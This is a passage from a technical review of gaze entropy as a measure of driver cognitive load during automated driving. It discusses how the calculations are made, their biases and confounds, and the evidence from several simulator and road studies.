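| Entropy of ordered pairs (bits) | 1.58 | 2.58 |

### Named regions or a grid

Named regions make the result easier to interpret, because a shift from the road to the mirror has a meaning in driving, but software must locate each region. *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* (Wiebel-Herboth, Krüger and Wollstadt, 2021) used eight regions in a simulator, including three mirrors, the speedometer and three lanes. A grid needs no labels, but a cell boundary may run through a mirror.

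Recent driving studies differ widely in how finely they divide the view. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 41 drivers taking over from automation, used a grid of only 3 × 3 cells. A driver who looks back and forth between the car ahead and the lane markings might never leave the central cell, which would give an entropy of 0. If each of the nine cells were divided into 100 smaller ones, and the same driver looked equally often at all 100 in the centre, the stationary entropy would be 6.64 bits out of a possible 9.81, or 0.68 when normalised. The two results are not comparable, even though normalisation puts them on the same scale.

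Chen and colleagues sorted gaze targets into four regions: cars, trucks, the road and roadside, and unknown targets. In their virtual-reality simulator, 63 people drove manually among automated trucks while the software recorded, ten times a second, the first object that the line of gaze met. The unknown targets were invisible walls and boxes that the simulator used to control traffic. Because these counted as a region, part of the entropy reflected how the simulator was built. The researchers also calculated an entropy from the horizontal gaze angle alone, in steps of 2 degrees, which avoids this problem.

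Some measures of spread don't require regions. *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features* fits an ellipse around the gaze points and reports its area. The ellipse can be misleading when a driver looks at only two places. For example, it will be very wide if the driver alternates between the left and right mirrors, although the stationary entropy is just 1 bit. The same study reports "sample entropy" and "approximate entropy", which measure how irregularly the gaze coordinates change over time. Despite their names, neither can be compared with the measures described here.

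### Fixations, raw samples and repeats

Sun and colleagues calculated shares from raw gaze samples rather than fixations, and Chen and colleagues also used raw samples because their system recorded no fixations. With raw samples, a long look counts more than a short one. This may suit stationary entropy if the aim is to measure how drivers divide their time, but it is a problem for transition entropy.

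At 60 samples a second, a fixation of 300 milliseconds produces 18 samples in the same place, so 17 of every 18 transitions between samples stay in the same region. If software counts them all, the driver who chooses at random among three regions scores about 0.37 bits instead of 1. If her fixations double in length, she scores 0.21 bits, although her choices are just as unpredictable. Entropy calculated this way mostly reflects how long her fixations last.

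Researchers usually avoid this by ignoring gaze shifts within the same area. Chen and colleagues merge consecutive samples on one region into a single visit. Goodridge and colleagues use fixations and leave out transitions within a cell. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of pilots, likewise counts gaze shifts from one cockpit region to another.

Repeats affect transition entropy even when the data are fixations. Suppose both imaginary drivers make five fixations on each region before moving on. With the repeats included, the driver with the fixed cycle scores 0.72 bits and the one who chooses at random scores 0.92. Without them, the scores are 0 and 1 again, so including the repeats hides most of the difference that transition entropy should reveal.

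Merging repeats can distort stationary entropy, though. If the driver with 85% of her fixations on the road and 5% on each of three other regions always looks back at the road between glances elsewhere, half of her visits are to the road and a sixth are to each of the other regions. Her normalised stationary entropy is then 0.90 when calculated from visits, instead of 0.42, so she seems to divide her gaze almost equally among the four regions when she mostly watches the road. Chen and colleagues avoid this by calculating stationary entropy from shares of samples and using visits only for transition entropy.

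*Strategic Gaze* (2026), a study of people playing a game, calculates stationary entropy from the long-run shares that the transition probabilities imply. In a long recording, these shares nearly match the observed ones if the transitions include repeats. If the transitions exclude repeats, the method gives shares of visits, which can cause the same distortion.

### Short recordings give entropies that are too low

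A score of 1 requires an equal share of fixations in every cell, and a short recording may not contain enough fixations to fill them. If a driver makes 30 fixations on a grid of 100 cells, the widest possible spread puts each fixation in a different cell, which gives log2 30, or 4.91 bits. The maximum for 100 cells is 6.64 bits, so the score cannot exceed 0.74. Dividing by log2 of the number of occupied cells would remove this limit, but then even three fixations in three different cells would score 1.

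At about three saccades a second, a driver makes about 30 fixations in ten seconds. Arutyunova and colleagues recalculated entropy every second from the latest ten seconds of recording. These frequent updates do not increase the number of fixations in each calculation.

The problem is worse for transition entropy, because a grid of 100 cells allows 9,900 different moves between cells and 30 fixations contain only 29 moves. If every fixation lands in a different cell, the data contain at most one move out of each cell, so the next cell appears perfectly predictable. The most scattered gaze possible therefore scores 0 bits, the same as a gaze that repeats a fixed cycle.

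This might explain part of the result for experienced drivers. People who keep their gaze within fewer cells return to each one more often, so the software can record more of the different moves they make out of it. Their estimated transition entropy could rise even if their habits were no less predictable. Arutyunova and colleagues chose their cell size as a compromise between detail and sparse data, but the calculation they describe doesn't correct for this bias.

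Estimates are also too low on average when the number of places is small. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018), a study of nerve-cell recordings, shows this mathematically for a sequence with two possible outcomes and finds that the error shrinks as the sample grows. If a driver chooses between two places by tossing a coin before every fixation, the true stationary entropy is 1 bit. With only two fixations, the estimate is 0 bits if both land in the same place and 1 bit if they land in different places. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. With four fixations, the average is 0.78 bits.

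Even in recordings of equal length, a driver who makes longer fixations makes fewer of them, so her entropy may fall just because the calculation has less data. Comparing equal numbers of fixations would be fairer, but the recordings would then vary in length.

Taking more samples per second does not help much either. *Roadway Design Matters* (2022), a cycling simulator study, used cells of 100 × 100 pixels and calculated stationary entropy from one second of data at a time, or 120 raw samples. But a person makes only about three fixations in a second. If the samples from each fixation stay in one cell, the entropy can hardly exceed log2 3, or 1.58 bits. *ORCLSim* (2021), a simulator for cyclists and pedestrians, used cells of the same size but five seconds of data, enough for about 15 fixations and up to about 3.9 bits. A difference between the two studies' average entropies could come entirely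 from the length of data each used.

In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, people walked through a virtual scene divided into 216 cells, and each calculation used 80 frames. During the early parts of the task, some people moved their gaze too little to give a meaningful transition entropy. The same problem could occur with a driver who stares at the road ahead, and a monitoring system should be able to assess such a driver.

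### Habits longer than one step

Transition entropy assumes that only the present fixation helps to predict the next one. Suppose a driver looks at the road, the left mirror, the road and the right mirror, and repeats this sequence. After the road, the next fixation is equally often on the left or right mirror, so the formula gives an uncertainty of 1 bit. After either mirror, the next fixation is always on the road, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. Half of the fixations are on the road, so the weighted average, which is the transition entropy, is 0.5 bits. But the last two fixations would predict the next one every time.

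Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues tested this assumption on 11 people who drove manually on a simulated motorway and overtook slowing cars. For four of them, fixations before the current one helped predict the next. For one driver, no earlier fixation helped significantly.

The researchers propose active information storage, which measures how much past fixations reduce uncertainty about the next one. Their software selects the useful fixations from the previous five, separately for each driver. In the four drivers with longer gaze habits, this measure showed gaze becoming more predictable after the lane change, while transition entropy showed no significant change. With so few drivers, the advantage is tentative. The method also needs a lot of data, because the researchers estimated the probabilities from each person's whole drive, which averaged 866 fixations, far more than a car could collect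 in a few seconds.

### Is there a best level of transition entropy?

*A review of gaze entropy as a measure of visual scanning efficiency* (Shiferaw, Downey and Crewther, 2019) proposes that transition entropy reflects how efficiently a person samples a scene. On this view, the brain predicts where useful information will be and moves the eyes there, but bright or moving objects also attract the gaze, and an intermediate level of entropy is best because it balances these two influences.

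Goodridge and colleagues give the example of a driver following another car. She needs a fairly regular pattern of looks at the car ahead and the mirrors, so very high transition entropy would mean she was looking around more erratically than the task required. If it was very low, she might keep repeating the same few looks and miss a pedestrian waiting to cross.

The idea is plausible but hard to test, because the best level depends on the task and the scene. A busy junction would need a different level from an empty motorway. Unless researchers specify the best range before they collect data, they can interpret a rise in entropy as either better scanning or erratic scanning, and a fall as either useful focus or neglect. Goodridge and colleagues make a more specific prediction that if the scene stays about equally complex, a driver at the best level should have similar transition entropy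 from one stretch of road to the next. Researchers can measure this consistency, but a driver with poor scanning habits might be just as consistent.

It is also unclear whether good drivers have a typical level of gaze entropy. Arutyunova and colleagues found that experienced drivers had higher transition entropy and lower stationary entropy than novices. They cite a study by Chung and colleagues in which experienced drivers had higher levels of both.

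### When the scene changes

Mikula, Mejía-Romero and colleagues (2020) object in *Eye-head coordination and dynamic visual scanning as indicators of visuo-cognitive demands* that transition entropy calculated from gaze locations depends heavily on what is in the scene. If a driver watches one car overtake, her gaze crosses several grid cells, so the entropy may rise even though she has attended to only one object. Regions that move with the objects avoid this problem, but entropy calculated from them still depends on the traffic. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, drivers spent 8% of their following time behind a truck when trucks made up 20% of the traffic they met, and 48% when trucks made up 80%. That difference alone could change the shares of gaze on cars and trucks.

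Mikula and colleagues instead divide the recording into periods of 120 milliseconds, about the length of the shortest fixation. They tested this method on 21 people who drove manually in a simulator while searching for a place name on a navigation screen. Their formula has the same form as the one for Ht, but i and j stand for periods of time. The first probability is the chance of a gaze shift between the road display and the navigation screen in period i, and the second is the chance of finding the same pattern of shifts in periods i and j.

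This should make the result less sensitive to movement within the road scene, but the calculation still depends on where the driver looks, because the software must distinguish the road from the navigation screen. The experiment did not calculate grid-based entropy from the same drives, so its results don't show how much the change helps. A measure of gaze shifts to a screen would have little data for a Level 2 driver who rarely looks away from the road.

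Differences in the scene also limit comparisons between simulators and roads. Arutyunova and colleagues used the same cameras and calculations in both settings and found that both entropy measures were lower on the road. They declined to interpret this difference directly because the routes differed and their calculations treated the scene as a flat surface. This ignores depth, and real objects are usually farther away than a simulator screen. A low-entropy threshold set in a simulator might therefore give many false alarms on the road.

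Sun and colleagues set cut-offs at percentiles of the values within a session instead of using fixed thresholds. This accounts for differences between drivers and settings, but some values always fall below the cut-off. A system that flagged the lowest tenth of a driver's values would flag a tenth of the drive even if her attention had been steady throughout.

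## Does gaze entropy track cognitive load during automated driving?

Stationary gaze entropy measures how widely a driver's gaze is spread. It falls under cognitive load in most drivers supervising a simulated Level 2 car. Transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the order of glances is, changes much less and rises in many drivers. But a car ahead also lowers stationary entropy, and automation tends to make people look around more. There is little evidence that entropy detects load better than simpler measures of how widely the eyes move.

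### Gaze narrows during mental work

Drivers who are busy with a mental task tend to look around less. Researchers call this visual tunnelling and usually measure it with the standard deviation of the gaze angle. A driver who looks equally often 10 degrees to the left, straight ahead and 10 degrees to the right has a standard deviation of about 8 degrees. If she looks only 5 degrees to each side, the standard deviation is about 4 degrees. Another measure, percent road centre, is the share of gaze that falls within a set area around the road ahead.

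*Sensitivity of eye-movement measures to in-vehicle task difficulty* (Victor, Harbluk and Engström, 2005) used data from 119 people on a motorway and in simulators. A listening task concentrated drivers' gaze on the road centre, while a harder task on a display drew it away. A camera that only checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road might therefore rate her as more attentive when she is on the phone.

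Goodridge and colleagues cite several studies of manual driving in which a mental task reduced the horizontal spread of gaze, and two of automated driving with similar results. They chose entropy over standard deviation because entropy can also describe the order in which people look at things.

### Both entropies fell in the Leeds experiment

In the Leeds hands-off experiment, 38 people supervised the automation with and without the 2-back task. The researchers calculated both entropies, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of 744 two-minute stretches of automated driving. The table shows the averages estimated with their statistical model.

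| Situation | Stationary, no task | Stationary, 2-back | Transition, no task | Transition, 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car ahead | 0.474 | 0.333 | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Car ahead | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.216 | 0.190 |

With no car ahead, the task lowered stationary entropy by 0.141, or about 30%. The model gives a 95% probability that the true average fall is between 0.101 and 0.178. Transition entropy fell by only 0.021, or about 10%, and the true average fall could be as small as 0.004.

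Goodridge and colleagues conclude that drivers under load did not explore the scene enough. The entropies show that drivers explored less, but not how much exploration was enough. The analysis covers only the automated stretches, so it does not test whether the drivers with the narrowest gaze missed anything.

### What 92% means

The researchers estimate that 92% of drivers would show lower stationary entropy during the task. That is, if someone recorded many stretches of driving from each person, average entropy would be lower with the task than without it in 92% of people. This percentage is not the accuracy of a detector, because the fall could be tiny and a single stretch could still give the wrong answer.

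The percentage can also be used to estimate how much drivers differ. If the changes follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.141 and 92% of them are below zero, then zero is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation between drivers is about 0.10. About one driver in six would then show a fall of less than 0.041, or a rise.

The researchers expect transition entropy to fall in only 66% of drivers, which implies that the change has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across drivers. Drivers therefore differ less in how their transition entropy responds, at least in absolute terms. The direction is less consistent because the average fall is small compared with those differences.

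These percentages come from a curve based on 38 people, and the paper is not entirely consistent about how their stationary entropy changed. It reports individual changes ranging from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.08, but according to the caption of one graph, everyone in the sample showed a fall.

The model can also estimate how well an alarm would work. For a typical driver with no car ahead, stationary entropy varies between two-minute stretches with a standard deviation of about 0.07 without the task and 0.06 with it. Suppose the software has been given this driver's two averages and sets the alarm halfway between them, at about 0.40. It would miss about 11% of the stretches with the task and go off in about 15% of those without it, which amounts to four or five false alarms in an hour of attentive supervising.

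Most drivers' usual stationary entropy differs from the overall average, and software would not have their individual averages at first. The uncertainty in the overall average suggests that the standard deviation between drivers is roughly 0.14, about as much as the task changes a driver's entropy. With one threshold for everyone, about 30% of drivers would have a usual level below it even when doing no task. The same calculation for pupil diameter gave about 40%, so entropy looks somewhat better, but it would still need a baseline for each driver.

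### Why transition entropy is harder to use

Transition entropy rose during the task in more than 40% of the Leeds drivers. The largest individual fall was 0.125 and the largest rise was 0.043. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that a rise could mean some people look around more erratically when their minds are busy.

It could also come partly from the calculation, which underestimates transition entropy when a driver's fixations are scattered over many cells. If the 2-back task confines her gaze to fewer cells, the underestimate shrinks and her estimated entropy rises, even if her gaze habits have not changed. This would hide part of any real fall in entropy. The paper does not describe a correction or give its cell size, but the team has published its data and code, so others could check.

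The researchers found that variation in transition entropy from one stretch to the next was a more consistent sign of load. With no car ahead, the entropy's standard deviation rose by 44% during the task, from about 0.016 to 0.023, and they expect a rise in 76% of drivers. They take this as evidence that load stops people from keeping their scanning at an efficient level.

That interpretation doesn't easily explain why a car ahead also raised the variation, by 35%, when drivers had no task. The researchers suggest that people following a car struggled to keep their scanning within the best range, but this car held a steady speed 25 metres ahead, and it is hard to see why that would make watching the road inefficient. The variation may partly reflect what was on the road in each stretch.

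It would also take a long time to measure. A standard deviation calculated from ten two-minute stretches, 20 minutes in total, typically has an error of about 24%. The ratio of the standard deviations from 20 minutes with a task and 20 minutes without would have an error of about a third, so for one driver a rise of 44% would be hard to tell from chance. The measure might be useful in research, where results can be averaged over many drivers, but a car could not use it to detect a phone call.

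### A car ahead also lowers entropy

When drivers had no 2-back task, a car ahead lowered their stationary gaze entropy by 0.041, a little under a third of the task's effect. Crundall and colleagues had earlier found that drivers narrowed their gaze when told to follow a car. The Leeds drivers were told to watch the whole road for hazards, but the car still seems to have drawn their gaze.

This affects an alarm more than one would expect from the averages. With the threshold at 0.40 and no car ahead, the alarm would go off for the same typical driver in about 15% of the stretches in which she was only supervising. A car ahead would raise that to about 35%, or ten times an hour, because her normal entropy would be much closer to the threshold.

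A production car usually detects whether there is a vehicle ahead to control its speed, so software could use a lower threshold when following one. But the Leeds experiment tested only one gap and one speed, and a lorry that blocks the view might narrow the gaze more than a small car does. Goodridge and colleagues note that even knowing the average effect of a car ahead would not identify drivers whose gaze narrows only slightly under load.

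Poor eyesight could have a similar effect. When Mikula and colleagues gave drivers contact lenses that blurred their vision, the drivers' time-based entropy fell. A driver who has left her glasses at home might therefore have a low reading even if she isn't on the phone, though her poor eyesight would itself be a reason for concern.

### Automation tends to spread the gaze

Supervising an automated car can spread drivers' gaze more widely, which is the opposite of a mental task's effect. In the earlier Leeds experiment on pupil size, this happened when Level 2 automation was on. Louw and Merat (2017) compared manual and Level 2 driving in a simulator with 60 people in *Are you in the loop?*, and also found that gaze was more spread out with automation, especially from side to side.

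Suppose the woman on the phone to her brother has a stationary entropy of 0.35 when she drives manually. With the automation on, she looks at the scenery and the dashboard more, and her entropy rises to 0.47. The call then narrows her gaze and lowers her entropy to 0.33. Software that compared this value with her manual driving would find almost no change, although the automation and the call had each changed her attention.

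A high reading is just as ambiguous. At 0.47 she could be checking her mirrors carefully or looking back and forth between the road, a billboard and her phone. The baseline should therefore come from automated driving and exclude long looks away from the road. The Leeds paper includes no analysis of entropy during manual driving, so it cannot show how much entropy differs between the two modes.

Less complete automation may narrow the gaze instead. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) studied 29 people in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed while the driver steers. The standard deviation of horizontal gaze was 7.3 degrees with cruise control on and 8.7 degrees with it off. Percent road centre, the share of gaze directed at the centre of the road, was 75.8% with it on and 71.9% with it off.

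The researchers suggest that having to steer kept drivers' eyes on the road. However, drivers could turn the system on and off whenever they liked. If they mostly used it on easy stretches with little reason to check the mirrors, their gaze would have been narrower anyway. The result is a reason not to assume that every kind of automation shifts entropy in the same direction, but it is weak evidence about how cruise control itself affects gaze.

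### What happens when the thinking stops and starts

Halin and colleagues also gave drivers a mental task with pauses between questions. In three of the six drives, a voice asked people to add pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 83 and 42. Each sum took about seven seconds, including the question. The researchers analysed about five minutes of motorway from each drive.

Over the whole stretch, the sums did not seem to narrow drivers' gaze. The standard deviation of horizontal gaze averaged about 8.0 degrees both with and without them, and the vertical standard deviation was slightly higher with them. Percent road centre was lower with the sums (73.3%) than without them (76.1%), the opposite of what earlier studies of listening tasks would suggest.

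Drivers' gaze was less spread out horizontally during the sums than in the pauses, with an average standard deviation of about 7.0 degrees compared with 8.3. Vertical gaze also narrowed during the sums and widened afterwards. The researchers had first suspected that adding numbers makes people look up, but separating the sums from the pauses pointed to a different explanation. Drivers may have been using the pauses to catch up on what they had missed, though the experiment did not test this.

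This is a problem for software that averages over minutes. The 2-back task in the Leeds experiment had no real pauses, so people's gaze stayed narrowed for the full two minutes. A conversation is more like the sums. If the woman's gaze narrows while her brother explains the estate agent's offer and widens while he looks for a document, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The fall of 0.141 may therefore be larger than a normal phone call would produce over the same period.

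A shorter averaging period might separate the thinking from the pauses, but a driver makes only about 20 fixations in seven seconds, too few to estimate entropy well on a fine grid. A standard deviation doesn't require a grid, and having so few fixations would probably affect it less.

Percent road centre was a poor measure of load even during the sums. It averaged about 74%, which was not significantly different from its average during the pauses and no higher than in drives without sums. The area counted as the road centre was 20 degrees wide and 15 degrees high, around the point where the driver looked most often. A driver could stop making wide glances to the mirrors and still look just outside that area as often as before. Halin and colleagues note that other studies have used circles or rectangles from 8 to 20 degrees across, so their percentages are hard to compare. Percent road centre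 depends on an arbitrary choice of area, much as entropy depends on the choice of grid.

### Older and more experienced drivers

Among the Leeds drivers, age accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much the 2-back task changed stationary entropy, and 19% for transition entropy. Both measures tended to fall in older drivers. In younger drivers, stationary entropy fell somewhat less, and transition entropy hardly changed or rose slightly.

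Goodridge and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to ignore irrelevant information as they age, so the task disrupts their scanning more. But older drivers also tended to score lower on the 2-back task (the correlation with age was −0.35), so the same digits may have been a heavier load for them. In that case, their entropy fell further because they were working harder, as it should if entropy measures load.

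The researchers recommend considering different thresholds for different ages, so that a smaller fall in gaze entropy would trigger an alarm for a younger driver. This would help only a little. If age explains 10% of the variation, knowing it would reduce the standard deviation between drivers from about 0.10 to 0.095. It would be better to base the threshold on measurements of each driver's gaze.

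Age had little effect on the Leeds drivers' entropy when they had no task. Arutyunova and colleagues also found no significant correlation between age and entropy, though entropy correlated weakly with driving experience. When they compared people of similar age, those with at least 13 years of experience had lower stationary entropy than those with seven years or less, both in the simulator and on the road. The more experienced group had higher transition entropy only on the road.

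An experienced driver under no extra load might therefore have gaze entropy slightly closer to that of a novice under load. The effect is small, as experience accounted for only about 2% of the variation in stationary entropy in each of the two cities where people drove. Experience could still have contributed to the age effect in the Leeds experiment, because the older drivers had probably held their licences longer. The paper did not analyse age and experience separately.

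Transition entropy responds to load too inconsistently for software to tell experience from load well using both entropies. The method could work in principle because experience goes with higher transition entropy and load with lower.

### Evidence from other laboratories

Pillai, Balasingam and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-Gaze Metrics for Cognitive Load Detection on a Driving Simulator*, tested gaze measures on 16 drivers. Goodridge and colleagues report that, in that study, stationary entropy distinguished plain driving, an easy 0-back task and the 2-back task from one another, while transition entropy distinguished none of them. This agrees with the Leeds finding that stationary entropy is the better measure, and suggests that it can also detect a lighter load.

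But the drivers were steering manually and did a detection response task throughout. The analysis compared the gap between average values with the variation around them, so it treated every difference between drivers as noise and did not show how many drivers followed the average pattern. The number of drivers and the tasks match those in the same group's later paper on filtering pupil size, so the two papers may use the same drives.

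An older experiment may favour transition entropy, but accounts of its findings differ. In 2008 Schieber and Gilland compared 14 young and 14 older drivers on a rural highway, with extra tasks of varying difficulty. According to Goodridge and colleagues, transition entropy fell as the tasks got harder, and it fell more in older drivers. Arutyunova and colleagues appear to describe the same findings as a fall in stationary entropy. If they are right, the result fits the Leeds one after all.

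The clearest effect came from a visual-spatial task, which may compete with looking at the road more directly than remembering spoken digits does. Schieber and Gilland reported no measure of how much the effect varied, so it is unclear from their paper whether entropy would have tracked load for most of the drivers.

The other main test with automation is less convincing. In *Comparing eye-tracking metrics of mental workload caused by NDRTs in semi-autonomous driving* (Chen, Sawaragi and Hiraoka, 2022), 36 students at Kyoto University used a keyboard to control a car on a desktop computer. The road scene consisted of coloured blocks to avoid. The students drove at Levels 0, 1 and 2 while doing one of three non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs). These were 2-back tasks using numbers on a tablet, spoken numbers or the direction of a beep. The students wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their workload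 on the NASA-TLX.

Chen and colleagues calculated stationary gaze entropy in two ways, from the gaze point's position in two dimensions and with its distance added as a third. The three-dimensional version had a correlation of −0.13 with rated workload across all tasks, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was stronger within the visual task (−0.31) and the two listening tasks (−0.22), but still weak.

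It is also doubtful that changes in load caused these negative correlations. In the beep task, average workload ratings fell from 72 at Level 0 to 53 at Level 2. If higher load lowers entropy, entropy should have risen. Instead, average three-dimensional entropy barely changed, from 62.3 to 62.6 on the paper's scale, and average two-dimensional entropy fell from 54.4 to 49.8. The correlations may therefore come mostly from differences between people or between tasks. For example, students who generally gave high ratings may also have had a narrower gaze.

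Every condition in Chen and colleagues' study included a 2-back task, so they could not compare a loaded driver with one who was only supervising. Load also changed together with the level of automation, which affects where people need to look. They report that a classifier using entropy and four other eye measures identified low, medium and high workload with 88.9% accuracy. But they had first expanded their small dataset by resampling averages, which removes much of the variation between individuals, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new driver.

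### Does entropy add anything to plain gaze spread?

Of the two entropy measures, only transition entropy depends on the order in which drivers look at different areas, and it was the less reliable one in the Leeds experiment. Stationary entropy mostly measures how widely gaze is spread, which researchers could already measure more simply.

A rough calculation shows how closely stationary entropy is related to the spread of gaze. If gaze follows a bell curve and the grid is fine enough, halving the standard deviation in one direction lowers entropy by 1 bit. During the 2-back task, the Leeds drivers' vertical standard deviation fell from about 3.4 degrees to 2.4, which would lower entropy by log2(3.4/2.4), or 0.5 bits. On a grid of 1,000 cells, the maximum entropy is about 10 bits, so the normalised score would fall by 0.05. If the horizontal standard deviation fell by the same proportion,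 the total fall would be 0.10, most of the measured fall of 0.141.

Gaze entropy and the standard deviation of gaze can still give different results. One long glance at a side window raises the standard deviation a lot but barely changes entropy, because it is only one fixation among many. Entropy might therefore be steadier when a driver makes a few unusual glances, but calculating it requires a grid and enough fixations to fill it. Goodridge and colleagues did not report how consistently the standard deviation changed across the same drivers, so their 92% figure for entropy cannot be compared directly with an equivalent figure for standard deviation.

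Tamura, Stent and colleagues come closer to a comparison in *Cognitive Distraction Detection Using Gaze and Pupil with an Interpretable Approach*. They recorded 52 people driving manually in a simulator, sometimes while repeating the previous number they had heard or judging whether spoken sentences made sense. They trained classifiers on 20-second clips and tested them on people not in the training set.

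Entropy alone detected the number task less well than the raw gaze coordinates. Adding entropy to the coordinates improved detection, but the researchers added the ratio of fixation time to saccade time in the same step, so the improvement may not have come from entropy. They also calculated entropy from just five seconds of data at a time, with the screen divided into five horizontal bands. A glance from the left mirror to the right one could stay within a single band and would not count as a move. A better way of calculating entropy might have improved its detection of the task.

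Tamura and colleagues' best classifier combined all signals, including pupil size, and scored 0.93 for the number task, meaning it would correctly rank a random clip with the task and one without it 93% of the time. For the sentences, which are more like a conversation, a classifier trained on the number task scored 0.73 to 0.74 at best, and training on sentences raised this only to 0.77. Tamura and colleagues think the sentences were a lighter load, which fits with drivers' pupils being smaller during them.

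The most useful single signals were the vertical position of the gaze and the distance to what the driver was looking at. Distracted drivers moved their eyes up and down in simpler patterns and were more likely to go 20 seconds without looking at anything close, such as the speedometer. This fits the narrower vertical gaze in the Leeds drives. If much of the fall in entropy comes from drivers no longer checking the dashboard, software could count those checks directly, which would be easier for an engineer to interpret.

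## Can these signals tell cognitive load from fatigue, stress or a busier road?

None of the three signals responds only to cognitive load. Sleep loss, alcohol, a demanding screen and the road also change them, sometimes in the same direction as load and by a larger amount. Combining signals can separate some of these causes. But if drivers are seldom under high load, most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector would be false.

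In most experiments, researchers start with a known cause, such as a mental task, and measure its effect, such as wider pupils. A monitoring system has to infer the cause from the signal, and several causes can produce the same reading. For example, a driver on the phone who has low stationary gaze entropy may be thinking about the conversation, or may just be following another car.

The table gives the direction of each effect, with gaze entropy split into its two measures. "Conflicting" means that studies disagree.

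| Cause | Pupil diameter | Saccade speed | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Wider | Conflicting | Lower in most drivers | Conflicting |
| Drowsiness | Narrower and less steady, but a weak guide to how sleepy people feel | Slower after long drives | Higher (nine drivers) | Higher (nine drivers) |
| Stress | Probably wider, through arousal | Little direct evidence | Lower in a study of pilots | Higher with anxiety in simulated flight |
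| Visual search | Wider in the laboratory | Faster in the laboratory when people must identify a target | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Change of scene | Wider or narrower, depending on brightness | Slower in town than on a highway | Higher in town, lower behind a car | Conflicting |

### Town, highway and a memory task

*Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* (Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of a mental task and a busier road in the same people. The researchers work for Harman, a car-electronics company. Their 685 participants drove manually in a simulator on an empty, flat highway and in a town with traffic, each with and without an N-back task. The four stages lasted five minutes each and came in random order. In the N-back task, drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when a letter matched the one that came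 one, two or three letters earlier, depending on the round. Two cameras recorded their eyes 60 times a second, but the researchers did not analyse pupil size.

The "accuracy" score for each measure is the share of people whose average changed in the expected direction between two stages. Like the 92% figure from the Leeds experiment, this is not the accuracy of a detector. Chance alone would give about 0.5. The table also includes the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which drivers filled in after each stage.

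| Measure | Highway, with or without N-back | Town, with or without N-back | Highway or town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Transition entropy | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Number of blinks | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Saccade speed | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Fixation duration | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Average of the eye measures | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average of the questionnaire scores | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
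| Each driver's mean rating | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Stationary entropy on the highway matched the questionnaire's best average accuracy of 0.81, but that average understates how well the questionnaire did. It includes ratings of physical demand, which scored only 0.53 because the memory task took almost no physical effort. Each driver's mean rating across the six scales scored 0.95. Drivers also knew whether they had just done a memory task, which probably raised the questionnaire's accuracy.

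The eye measures were best at separating town from highway because the scene largely determines where people look. The simulated highway had no traffic. In town, drivers had to watch other cars and follow a marked route, so they made shorter fixations over a wider area. Bakhchina and colleagues treat town driving as a higher load, and drivers rated it as more demanding. But the 0.92 for stationary entropy probably reflects the view more than mental effort, and a car can use its map to detect that it is in a town.

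A bigger problem for a monitoring system is that town driving and the N-back task had opposite effects on some eye measures, although both supposedly raised load. Town driving raised stationary entropy and the N-back task lowered it. Fixation duration and blinking also changed in opposite directions. When drivers did the N-back task in town, most of the eye measures moved towards their values for plain highway driving. Software that ignored the type of road could therefore mistake a distracted driver in town for an undistracted one on a highway.

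Saccade speed was the only measure that fell in both cases. It was also one of the weakest, and the paper doesn't describe comparing saccades of equal size, so a change in saccade size could explain some of the effect.

Transition entropy is especially hard to interpret. The paper's results section reports it as higher on the highway, but part of the discussion reports it as higher in town. According to the results, the N-back task lowered it on the highway and raised it in town. The researchers calculated entropy over windows of only 30 seconds, each with at most about 90 fixations, so sparse data could explain part of the rise in town, as they could at Leeds.

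The eye measures also correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how loaded they felt. None of the reported correlations was stronger than 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation, and none was significant within the highway stages. The researchers had also excluded 183 of their 868 original participants, for reasons that included poor eye recordings and poor N-back scores, but a carmaker could not exclude such drivers.

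Smaller changes in the road can also affect gaze. Halin and colleagues found that the vertical spread of gaze averaged 7.2 degrees in medium traffic with roadworks and 6.5 degrees without them. The difference between drives with and without mental sums was smaller (6.9 versus 6.5 degrees).

### Sleep loss, alcohol and stimulants

Lack of sleep seems to scatter a driver's gaze, whereas load usually narrows it. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues, 2018), nine people drove a real car on a closed track for up to two hours, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. Without sleep, both measures of gaze entropy rose, and the drivers made fewer fixations and left their lane nearly four times as often.

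The size of the rise in entropy is uncertain. The paper gives the averages in bits per minute, and six of the nine sleep-deprived drivers stopped early. If the calculation divided each drive's entropy by its length, shorter drives would have had higher values for that reason alone. The fitted curve for stationary entropy starts slightly lower after the sleepless night (0.262) than after normal sleep (0.266).

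The link with lane departures is firmer, because the researchers analysed it minute by minute. Even so, stationary entropy alone flagged 75% of the minutes with a lane departure and 56% of those without one. A model that used only whether the person had slept and how long they had been driving ranked a minute with a departure above a minute without one 75% of the time. Adding all the eye measures raised this to 79%.

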